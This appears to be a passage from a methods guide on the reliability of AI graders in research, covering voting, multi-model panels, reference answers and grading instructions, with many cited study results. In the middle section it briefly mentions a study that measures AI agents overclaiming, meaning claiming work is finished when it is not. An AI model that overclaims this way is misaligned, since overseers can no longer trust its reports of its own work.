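A repeat on 255 new questions gave a weaker result. The chosen rule looked 0.121 better by exact matching but was 0.017 worse by human marks, with an interval from −0.031 to +0.060. The interval includes zero unless the 32 cases where the model declined to answer count as failures. The apparent advantage disappeared under human marking in both the pilot and the repeat, but the evidence that the chosen rules are worse comes mainly from the pilot.

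The paper also shows that error rates alone can miss a grader's effect on a finding. One AI grader favored the wrong rule on every run for one model and dataset. The researchers shuffled its errors separately among the correct and incorrect answers from that model and dataset, which left its error rates unchanged. The grader favored the wrong rule in only 8.2% of the shuffles. Its original errors had fallen on answers where the rules differed most.

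The finding from Akimitsu's economics exam held up with a second grader. Grok 4.3 was the main grader, and Gemini 3.1 Pro independently re-marked a sample of responses to prompts that had asked for an explanation. Neither model took the exam. Both graders returned a verdict on 2,634 responses.

| | Gemini accepts | Gemini rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grok accepts | 1,485 | 6 |
| Grok rejects | 56 | 1,087 |

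The graders agreed on 97.6% of the responses. Grok was stricter in 56 of the 62 disagreements, so accuracy was 56.6% under its grading and 58.5% under Gemini's. But on this sample the red herring lowered accuracy by almost the same amount under both, 15.0 points with Grok and 15.2 with Gemini.

The effect hardly changed because Grok was stricter than Gemini by almost the same amount on both versions of the problems. Gemini accepted 50 more responses in total. If the sample was split evenly between the two versions, a change of 0.2 points in the effect is about three responses, so those 50 must have divided roughly 26 to 24.

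This even split is plausible because the red herring changed the models' conclusions much more than their writing style. When the prompt asked for an explanation, 93.2% of responses to the clean problems contained one, compared with 92.4% with the red herring. The final answer followed from the reasoning in 85.9% of responses to the clean problems and 84.6% with the red herring. The reference answer and worked solution were also identical for both versions. If the grader is too strict on some style of answer, that style would therefore appear about equally often in each condition.

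The graders' disagreements were also too few to explain the effect. If all 56 responses that only Gemini accepted had come from one version and all 6 that only Grok accepted had come from the other, the effect would have changed by about 4.7 points, assuming each version had half of all the responses. That would still leave a drop of more than 10 points, although a change of that size could have reversed a 3-point effect.

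Despite this agreement, the two graders could share mistakes, because both are language models and both had the same reference solution. If both were more likely to accept a wrong answer to the red-herring version, the true drop would be larger than either estimate, and comparing the two graders would not reveal this.

The test also doesn't cover the exam's other finding, that asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points. Asking for one also raised the share of responses with an explanation from 58.3% to 92.8%, so some of those 6 points could come from Grok accepting explained answers more readily. Gemini's marks can't rule this out because it re-marked only responses to prompts that had asked for an explanation. It would need to re-mark responses to both kinds of prompt.

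### Changing only the suspected feature

If the researcher suspects that a feature of the responses, such as length or hedging, misleads the grader, the most direct test is to grade two versions of each answer that differ only in that feature. The set should include both correct and wrong answers, because a feature can make a grader either stricter or more lenient.

A failure shows that the feature can mislead the grader, but the effect on a study depends on how often the feature appears in each condition. Suppose hedging raises the false rejection rate by 4 points, and 60% of correct responses hedge in one condition but only 10% in the other. If true accuracy is 70% in both, hedging would create a difference of 0.70 × 0.50 × 4 = 1.4 points in measured accuracy, which could explain a 1-point finding but not a 10-point one.

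The two versions must mean the same thing. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini rejects correct answers that begin with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". They wrote short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In an 80-item pilot, the grader accepted 95% of the assertive correct answers but only 60% of the hedged ones.

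Datta and Baitalik then read the errors and found unnatural or ambiguous Hindi sentences that the grader could have misread. They simplified the wording, added quality checks and built a set of 5,120 items. After these changes, the grader accepted 99.84% of the assertive correct answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones.

Bad test sentences almost certainly caused part of the 35-point penalty. It is unclear how much, because the pilot used only five questions and the final set used 320. The pilot had only 20 correct answers in each style, so the penalty amounted to seven answers. A couple of awkward questions, repeated across four languages, could account for most of it.

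Hedging still mattered when the grader compared two answers. The grader was allowed to call a tie, but given an assertive and a hedged version of the same correct answer, it preferred the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called a tie in the other four. When the hedged answer was right and the assertive one wrong, it chose the right one in 1,277 of 1,280 cases. A grader can therefore pass this test when it marks answers one at a time and fail it when it ranks them, so the researcher should run the test in the same format as the study. These results come from a single grader marking short facts and may not hold for other graders or longer answers.

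Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* to test whether graders penalize non-standard English. They wrote 40 correct and 20 wrong answers to questions in basic science and quantitative reasoning. Each answer had one version in standard American English and one with features common among second-language writers, such as missing articles and different word order. Three small open models graded both versions and were instructed to ignore grammar and judge only whether the writer understood the concept.

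One grader, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted all 40 correct answers in standard English but rejected 2 of them in the second-language version. The other two graders accepted every correct answer in both versions.

Kamalov and colleagues conclude that the bias exists and that it is about 5 points for this grader. Two answers are weak evidence for either claim. If the language made no difference, two disagreements would still go in the same direction half the time, which is why their test gives p = 0.5. The interval for a rate of 2 in 40 runs from 1.4% to 16.5%, and even for the graders with no false rejections it extends to 8.8%. The study would need about 157 pairs to have a good chance of confirming a one-directional rate of 5%.

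The graders' probabilities give somewhat stronger evidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before returning one, and researchers can read these probabilities from open models. Qwen2.5-7B's average probability for "correct" fell from 99.3% for standard English to 93.9% for the second-language versions (p = 0.043), and the probability was lower on 95% of the items. For the other two graders, the average fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. A change in probability can show that a feature influences a grader even when no verdicts change, but measured accuracy is affected only if verdicts change.

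Mistral-7B never rejected a correct answer in either version, but this is less reassuring than it looks because it also accepted 6 of the 20 wrong answers in standard English and 5 in the second-language version. It may accept second-language answers only because it accepts almost any answer close to the topic. With stricter instructions, it could still penalize non-standard English.

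## Using several votes or several graders

An AI grader can give the same answer different marks on different runs, so researchers often run it several times and keep the majority verdict, or have several models vote. Both methods can remove errors that vary from vote to vote, but not errors that most of the votes share, and these shared errors tend to make a grader too strict or too lenient.

### What a majority does to one answer

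Suppose a grader rejects a particular correct answer with probability r each time it runs. A majority of five rejects the answer if at least three of the votes do, which happens with probability

10r³(1 − r)² + 5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵

This is about 0.06 when r is 0.2 and about 0.84 when r is 0.7. Voting makes the grader's more common verdict even more likely, so it helps when r is below one half and hurts when r is above it.

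| Votes | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.4% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5.8% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| 11 | under 0.01% | 1.2% | 92.2% | 99.97% |

A real audit set contains both kinds of answer. Suppose that 90 of 100 correct answers are plain numbers, which a single vote rejects with probability r = 0.05, and the other 10 are in an awkward form, with r = 0.9. One vote rejects 13.5 answers on average, 4.5 plain and 9 awkward. A majority of five rejects about 10.0, of which only 0.1 are plain. Adding more votes barely changes the total, because the majority of five already rejects nearly all the awkward answers and almost none of the plain ones.

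A researcher can check whether voting is worth the extra grading by grading only the falsely rejected answers a second time. The more of them the grader rejects again, the less voting can help. In this example, the grader would reject 62% of them again, compared with only 13.5% if every correct answer had the same chance of rejection.

Voting can also widen a gap between two conditions. Suppose r is 0.4 for every correct answer in one condition and 0.6 in the other. With one vote, the false rejection rates are 20 points apart. With a majority of five, they are 32% and 68%, about 37 points apart. Few graders reject that many correct answers overall, but a group of awkward answers within a study could easily have rates like these.

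### Repeated votes from one model

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how many votes it takes to get a stable verdict. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times. A single vote matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 votes, and 95% took 11. On the 15 pairs with the least stable verdicts, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%.

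These figures measure stability, because the study compared each grader with its own long-run verdict and had no independent record of which response was better. The two graders' 50-vote majorities disagreed on 7 of the 29 pairs. More votes from either model would probably not resolve those disagreements.

Voting may help less with newer graders. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished. It graded each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so voting would have changed only about 2% of the verdicts.

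Mathematical answers give a more direct test. *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (Bhandari and Pardos, 2025) tested three OpenAI models as graders on 18,000 worked solutions to 20 algebra questions. Six other language models had written the solutions, and people had already marked them. Each OpenAI model was given the correct answer and marked every solution once, then ten more times for a majority vote.

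| Grader | Agreement, one vote | Agreement, ten votes | Measured accuracy, one vote | Measured accuracy, ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.64% | 91.93% | 47.87% | 47.84% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.42% | 94.47% | 45.41% | 45.45% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 92.26% | 93.07% | 43.91% | 44.36% |

Human graders marked 43.97% of the solutions correct. Voting removed about one in seven of GPT-4o's grading errors, but the share of solutions it marked correct stayed 3.9 points too high. The percentages imply that false acceptances fell from 6.6% to 6.0% of all answers and false rejections from 2.7% to 2.1%. Both fell by 0.6 points, so the signed error did not change.

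On question 5, voting made GPT-4o much stricter. Human graders had marked 403 of the 900 answers correct. GPT-4o rejected 85 of these with one vote and 112 with ten, while its false acceptances fell from 69 to 49. Its signed error went from −1.8 points to −7.0. The calculation predicts this if GPT-4o rejected a group of the correct answers more than half the time. The overall figures show only an improvement, which is a reason to compare one vote with several on each question separately.

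In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had three small models grade answers from 46 students to 130 open questions and coding exercises from a programming course, with partial credit in steps of 0.25. A single vote gave scores well below those of four human graders. The most common score among 20 votes was closer, but still too low.

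The regression also shows that votes need some randomness to be useful. Nearly identical votes add little, even though 20 of them cost 20 times as much as one. For GPT-4.1-nano in its least random setting, the estimated chance of a correct score rises from about 80% with one vote to 83% with 20. In the most random setting, it rises from 80% to about 85%.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, show how the gain from extra votes can be predicted from ρ, the intraclass correlation of errors among votes on the same answer. ρ would be 1 if every vote made the same errors. When models chose the better of two responses on LLMBar, a deliberately tricky test set, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for repeated votes from Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three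 and 48.2% with five.

The model assumes that each answer has its own probability of receiving the right mark, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the accuracy of one vote and s = 1/ρ − 1. Its predictions for majority votes from a single AI model had a median error of 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on a second dataset. Treating the votes as independent gave median errors of 7.8 and 9.3 points.

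If a grader is right 90% of the time, taking the majority of five independent votes would raise accuracy to 99.1%. With a correlation of 0.7 between votes, accuracy would be only 90.5% under the beta model.

### Panels of different models

Different models might make different mistakes, in which case a panel would do better than repeated votes from one model. The formula that adjusts for several responses to one question also converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

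effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 divided by the mean correlation over all pairs of graders. A panel with a mean correlation of 0.4 therefore never provides more than 2.5 effective votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so together they gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five graders already gave 1.96. Using models from more companies hardly helped, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

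The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the nine models were wrong on 28% to 36% of all the items. Marking a number against a reference answer is much less ambiguous, but ambiguity alone doesn't explain the correlation, which was 0.44 on RewardBench, where each pair of responses has an agreed better one.

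The panel was right on 72.0% of the main items, and its best member on 71.8%. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5, 2.5 and 2.8 points. Weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy made little difference. A researcher normally can't tell which grader is best, but can find out with an audit set that has known answers. The researcher should choose the grader on one half of the questions and measure its error rates on the other, because the chosen grader's score on the first half is partly luck.

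Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They made ten graders by giving five small open models two prompts each, and each grader chose the better of two responses. For these graders, the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 effective votes.

Hossain and colleagues warn that this number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Their results on 400 RewardBench pairs show why.

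| Panel | Average accuracy of one grader | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The third panel has the fewest effective votes but the most accurate majority. Its members make few errors, but many of those errors are on the same pairs, so the majority is only slightly better than a single member. Adding weaker models brought in more independent errors but lowered the majority's accuracy on this dataset. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

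Neither of these studies tested graders that mark a number against a reference answer, though the algebra study comes closer. On its question 9, human graders marked 94 of the 900 answers wrong. Each of the three AI graders, deciding by a majority of ten votes, accepted 88 of those 94, so all three must have accepted at least 76 of the same answers. Either the AI graders share a mistake or the human marks are wrong. A panel of the three models would accept most of these answers unanimously either way, so someone has to read the answers to find out which explanation is right.

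A researcher can calculate the correlation directly from an audit by giving each grader a 1 for every answer it mismarks and a 0 for every answer it marks correctly, then correlating these lists for each pair of graders. Correct and wrong answers are worth analyzing separately, because graders may share their false rejections but not their false acceptances. The formula also works for repeated votes. In the example of 100 correct answers, the correlation between votes is 0.56, so five votes are worth about 1.5 independent votes.

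Extra votes don't increase the number of answers in a study, either. Ten graders voting on 100 response pairs produce 1,000 votes, and a significance test that treats them as 1,000 separate observations will overstate the significance of any difference. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs from their data. In the worst-affected category, the test that counted every vote separately reported a significant difference in 28% of samples where a test with one observation per pair did not. For mathematics, the figure was at most 2%.

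### Graders that have no reference answer

A grader that has to work out the right answer itself tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

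Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for the other models. Weaker models scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Stronger models scored too low, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong. Models from the judge's own company sometimes gained the most.

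An invented example shows the effect on a comparison. The judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 900 |
| Correct, and the judge is also correct | 570 | 790 |
| Both wrong | 170 | 90 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 102 | 54 |
| Accepted by the judge | 672 | 844 |

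The true gap is 30 points and the measured gap is 17.2. The judge rejects 5% of the weaker model's correct answers and 12% of the stronger model's, so its error rates differ between conditions.

Numeric questions have more possible wrong answers than multiple-choice questions, but some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. If a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h, its average speed is 40 km/h, but many solvers would average the two speeds and get 45. If several graders make this mistake, a panel without a reference answer will confidently accept 45. Giving the graders the reference answer should remove most of this problem, because they then only have to compare two numbers.

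### Choosing a voting rule

Instead of taking a majority, a panel can accept an answer if any vote accepts it, or reject it if any vote rejects it. Each of these rules reduces one error rate and raises the other. The table applies them to three independent votes from Grader A, the strict grader from the first section, with a true accuracy of 70%.

| Rule | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Measured accuracy |
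|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 15.0% | 3.3% | 60.5% |
| Majority of three | 6.1% | 0.3% | 65.8% |
| Accept if any vote accepts | 0.3% | 9.7% | 72.7% |
| Reject if any vote rejects | 38.6% | under 0.01% | 43.0% |

Real votes are correlated, so all three rules would change the rates less than this. If every vote made the same errors, the rules would give identical marks.

Some of the studies above sent only the exact checker's rejections to an AI grader, which is an accept-if-any rule with two votes. The checker's errors are mostly false rejections, so this works well if the AI grader rarely accepts wrong answers. If the AI grader is lenient, all of its false acceptances remain.

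When graders are lenient, rejecting an answer on a minority of votes can work much better than requiring a majority. In *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* (AICET, National University of Singapore), 14 models checked feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty student programs. They recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The largest error in the estimated quality of a model's feedback was 17.6% with single graders and 14.8% with a majority vote. It fell to 2.8% when four of the 14 votes were enough to reject.

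A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the 14 votes are independent and each rejects 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback.

| Votes needed to reject | Invalid feedback rejected | Valid feedback rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 44% |
| 4 | 48% | 0.2% |
| 8 (a majority) | 1% | under 0.01% |

Under these assumptions, a majority vote would catch even less invalid feedback than a single grader. Requiring only one rejection would catch nearly all the invalid feedback but throw out almost half of the valid feedback.

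About 9.7% of the graders' outputs in the Singapore study were missing or unreadable. The majority rule was very sensitive to these missing votes, but the four-vote veto was not. Researchers should decide beforehand how their rule treats a missing vote, and should use an odd number of votes for a majority so that ties are rare.

The threshold of four suits a lenient panel of 14 on that task. A strict panel would need the opposite rule, which accepts an answer if a minority of votes accept it. The 2.8% describes an estimated overall rate, in which false acceptances and false rejections can cancel, so it doesn't mean that 97% of individual marks were right. A researcher can choose the threshold on half of the audit questions and measure both error rates on the other half, or keep a simple rule and correct the overall result statistically.

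### Sending split votes to a person

Votes can also show which answers a person should check. Korthals and colleagues measured certainty as the share of the 20 votes that went to the most common score. The votes were mostly unanimous when that score was correct and more varied when it was wrong. They flagged every answer with a certainty below 70% and replaced its score with a human grader's. They chose the threshold on the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

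Korthals and colleagues report that combining several votes with review improved accuracy and cut manual grading time by 40% to 90% compared with marking everything by hand. On the first assignment, only about 7% of student grades from a single GPT-4.1-nano vote fell within the human graders' range, compared with 61% after 20 votes plus review. All the AI graders were still slightly too strict after review, by 0.009 to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of the four human graders was also too strict by 0.009.

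Reviewing split votes misses any error on which all the votes agree. In the example of 100 correct answers, a majority of five votes wrongly rejects about 10, about 6 of them unanimously. A person who read every split vote would read about 24 answers and correct about 4 errors. With five votes, a 70% agreement threshold flags only the 3–2 splits, so the person would read about 3 answers and correct about 1 error.

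Panels of different models may be more useful for finding doubtful answers than for deciding them. Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, almost none of these verdicts would have been wrong. But the other 681 items contained 251 of the panel's 280 errors, so a reviewer who read that 68% of the items could have caught 90% of the errors. Korthals and colleagues also found that combining their three models made flagging more effective.

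*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares vote agreement with two other signals of a doubtful mark, the grader's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its verdict. Those two need only one run. The audit set can show which of the three signals best separates right marks from wrong ones for a particular grader.

Whichever signal the researcher uses, someone should also read separate random samples of the unanimous acceptances and unanimous rejections. If 6 of 100 sampled rejections turn out to be correct answers, about 6% of the unread ones probably are too. The samples should cover every condition. If 30% of answers get split votes in one condition and 10% in the other, reviewing the split votes will correct more errors in the first, which alone can change the measured difference between them.

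## Writing fuller grading instructions

Every vote uses the same instruction, so extra votes repeat the mistakes it causes. If the instruction doesn't mention rounding and the grader usually requires an exact match, most votes will reject a rounded answer. A fuller instruction can remove such errors, but it can also add new ones, for example if the reference answer is wrong or the wording makes the grader too cautious.

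### One question, two instructions

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five AI models mark GPT-3.5's answers to British school-exam questions and university textbook questions. One question asks how much longer a 100.0 m soccer field is than a 100.0-yard American football field. The textbook answer is 9.4 yards. Suppose a model responds:

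> 100 m is 109.361 yards, so the soccer field is about 9.361 yards (28.1 feet) longer.

This is correct, since 9.361 rounds to 9.4. A bare instruction, given along with the question and the response, might read:

> Reference answer: 9.4 yards. Is the response correct? Reply "correct" or "incorrect".

A grader could reject the response because 9.361 is not 9.4, because "about" sounds unsure, or because there is a second figure in feet. The risk is real, since all five graders in the physics study gave no marks to an answer of 9.361 yards. (Yeadon and colleagues blame an overly strict comparison with the textbook value. But they describe the case among those marked without a reference, so the cause may have been something else.)

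A fuller instruction settles all three points:

> Compare the response's final answer with the reference answer, 9.4 yards. To get the reference answer, convert 100.0 m to 109.36 yards and subtract 100.0, which gives 9.36 and rounds to 9.4. Accept any final answer from 9.35 to 9.45 yards, or the same length in another unit if the response names the unit. If there is no unit, assume yards. Accept "about" or "probably" if the response settles on one length. Reject a response that offers two different lengths without choosing, or that gives no final answer. Ignore the working and any extra information unless they change the final answer. Write down the final answer you found, then write "correct" or "incorrect" on the last line.

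Each addition targets a different error, and most carry a risk of their own.

| Addition | Error it targets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Accepting a plausible wrong answer | A wrong reference causes false rejections |
| Rules of equivalence | Rejecting 3/4 when the reference is 0.75 | A broad rule accepts a different quantity |
| Tolerance and units | Rejecting a rounded or converted answer | A wide tolerance accepts near misses |
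| Rule for hedges and extra material | Rejecting "about 9.361"; accepting a response that names two answers | The rule may affect one condition more than another |
| Worked solution | Misreading what the reference means | The grader rejects other valid methods |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Overlooking a missing part | Errors on separate criteria add up |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Slips in finding or comparing the answer | Higher cost, and a longer output to parse |

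The range "9.35 to 9.45" should be easier to apply than "within 0.5%", because the grader doesn't have to calculate anything. Without a stated tolerance, graders choose their own. In the physics study, all five graders saw a reference of 5,760 N and accepted an answer of about 5,882 N, which is 2% too high. The human markers had given that answer no credit because it was the force on the wrong surface. By contrast, the 9.361 yards that the graders rejected is only 0.4% from the textbook value.

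The exact checker has to use the same range and rules as the instruction, or the audit will count a disagreement about the rules as a false rejection.

Whoever writes the instructions also needs to decide whether a student's working counts. *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) presents about 53,000 answers collected from a mathematics tutoring service used in several African countries. One question asks for 3² + 3¹, and one student wrote "=6+6 =12". The final answer is correct, but the working is wrong because the sum should be 9 + 3. The service's rule-based program marked the answer wrong, and a person marked it correct. An AI grader could do either unless the instructions specify whether working counts.

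### What a reference answer changes

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grader can judge answers to questions it can't solve itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions with corrected reference answers. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response. Five of the same models then graded the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one.

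The table gives each grader's kappa with the human marks, split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

| Grader | Solved: no reference | Solved: own answer | Solved: human reference | Not solved: no reference | Not solved: own answer | Not solved: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
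| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

A grader's marks agreed with the human marks only slightly better than chance on questions it could not solve, unless it had a human-written reference. This was true even though each mark was the majority of five votes. Having the grader write its own answer first didn't reliably help either, since its answers to these questions were wrong.

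With a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa is higher on the questions it failed (0.81) than on those it solved (0.59). This may only be because kappa tends to be lower when most answers are correct, and other models probably also did well on the questions GPT-4o solved.

A good reference also made up for a weaker grader. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a higher kappa than GPT-4o without them, both on questions the grader had solved and on questions it had not.

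The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions that GPT-4o had solved, the five graders together had a kappa of 0.69 (±0.06) when given human-written references and 0.61 (±0.07) when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. These ranges overlap. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.21 with deliberately wrong references, and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question.

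Using model-written references without checking them is risky. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and 15 of those references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

### References mostly prevent false acceptances

In the physics study, reference solutions reduced overly generous grading. Yeadon and colleagues had three people and the five AI graders mark 1,151 of GPT-3.5's answers, with and without the official solution. Most questions were worth one or two marks. Without solutions, all five AI graders gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With solutions, this happened only twice.

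For example, one question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. When the graders weren't given the reference solution, they all accepted 4.2 million newtons, which counts only the force from the water. The reference answer, 28 million newtons, also counts the force from the air above the water. A grader given the reference solution doesn't have to guess which force the question means.

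The opposite error became slightly more common. The number of answers that deserved full marks but got zero from all five graders rose from 9 without solutions to 12 with them. An increase of three could easily be chance, and these counts exclude answers on which the graders disagreed.

The average errors are better evidence because they include all the answers. Yeadon and colleagues averaged the five graders' marks and measured how far that average was from the human mark, as a share of the marks available. They report this error for all the answers and for the 652 that had earned full marks, which is enough to calculate the error on the rest.

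| | No solution | Official solution |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,151 answers | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| 652 answers with full human marks | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| The other 499 answers | about 0.19 | about 0.08 |

On an answer that deserves full marks, a grader can err only by being too strict. Giving the grader the official solutions did not reduce that error, but it more than halved the error on wrong and partly correct answers. A strict grader therefore also needs rules for equivalence, tolerance and hedging, which are the parts of an instruction that address false rejections.

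The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of providing solutions, because the instruction that came with the solution was also the only one that told graders to be strict about what earned credit. The solution alone might have reduced false rejections, and the stricter wording might have canceled that gain.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the graders false solutions, made by, for example, flipping a sign, doubling the main number or moving the decimal point. The average error rose to 0.316. On answers that had received full marks from humans, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 across graders, so the graders often, but not always, followed the false solution. Krumdick and colleagues also saw some graders identify a reference as wrong and disregard it.

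If a grader sometimes overrules the reference answer and uses its own, the researcher can't tell which answer a given mark was based on. The instructions could instead require the grader to mark against the reference and to report separately if the reference looks wrong. A person can then check the flagged questions.

### When the reference list is incomplete

Some questions have correct answers that are missing from the reference list. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, in which exact matching favored the wrong confidence rule, also tests FactForm, an AI grader designed for such questions. FactForm combines the reference answers with facts from Wikipedia.

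A language model first writes search queries from the question and condenses the results into a short note. The response plays no part in the search, so a persuasive wrong answer can't steer it. The grader then fills in a form with five fields, always in the same order:

1. Does the response commit to an answer?
2. How does that answer relate to the references?
3. Does the note support it?
4. Does the grader's own knowledge support it?
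5. Does the response contain a material error?

A program turns the choices into a score from 0 to 1. An answer that matches a reference gets full credit, whatever the note contains. If there is no match, the program relies on the note and uses the grader's own knowledge only when the note doesn't settle a different answer. A material error always reduces the score. The grader's own estimate of whether the answer is correct has a 10% weight in the final score.

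The researchers fixed the design, ran it on 998 new trivia answers and had people fact-check 400 of them. The checkers judged 384 to be clearly correct or incorrect. Strict error is how far the scores of correct answers fall below 1 on average, and lenient error is the average score of incorrect answers. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are the false rejection and false acceptance rates.

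| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error |
|---|---|---|
| References only, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| References only, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 |
| References only, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |
| FactForm without the retrieved facts | 0.115 | about 0.06 |
| FactForm without the form | 0.114 | about 0.07 |

(The approximate figures follow from the reported averages of the two errors.)

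FactForm's strict error is about half that of the best grader given only references. Its lenient error is about the same as the five-point grader's and well above the simplest grader's. Removing either the facts or the form raises the strict error by about 0.03, so both seem to help.

The improvement came from answers that the dataset's original labels had marked incorrect. Those labels rely on the references, and about 30% of the answers they marked incorrect were factually correct. On answers the labels had marked correct, the simplest grader did better than FactForm. Its two errors averaged 0.192, compared with 0.244 for FactForm. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the underlying model, FactForm no longer had a lower average error than the graders with references only.

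A numeric question with one computed answer rarely has this problem, so retrieved facts are unlikely to be worth adding. One result from the development work does apply to these questions. Some earlier graders could return "cannot judge", and 79% to 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct, so counting them as incorrect would mostly add false rejections. An instruction that allows this verdict should state when to use it, and someone should read the responses that receive it.

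### Worked solutions, separate criteria and reasoning

A worked solution can show the grader how the reference answer was derived and which intermediate values to expect. The references in *No Free Labels* include both the final answer and the reasoning, so its results don't show how much the reasoning adds. For a simple numeric question, the reasoning may add very little. The main danger is that a grader will accept only the method used in the solution. Yeadon and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling graders to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct.

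Breaking the verdict into criteria sounds like an obvious improvement, but the evidence for it is poor. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric, a written description of what earns each score:

- give the grader the whole rubric in one instruction
- have a language model rewrite the rubric first
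- check each item on a list in a separate run and add up the results
- have a language model split the rubric into weighted criteria
- let a program search for better wording

Dev and colleagues tested these methods with five models on student essays, answers about biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. Experts had already scored all four sets. Putting the whole rubric in one instruction was the most accurate method overall. Splitting it into weighted criteria consistently did worse, and the rewritten rubrics and automatic search often added noise or fitted the practice data too closely. Checking items separately had no consistent advantage, though they think it may help with small models or long lists.

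The report's main result is that the single-rubric method reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with other grading models. Those models had received the same kind of single-rubric instruction, so the reduction comes from using better models. The evidence for using a single rubric comes from the comparison among the five methods.

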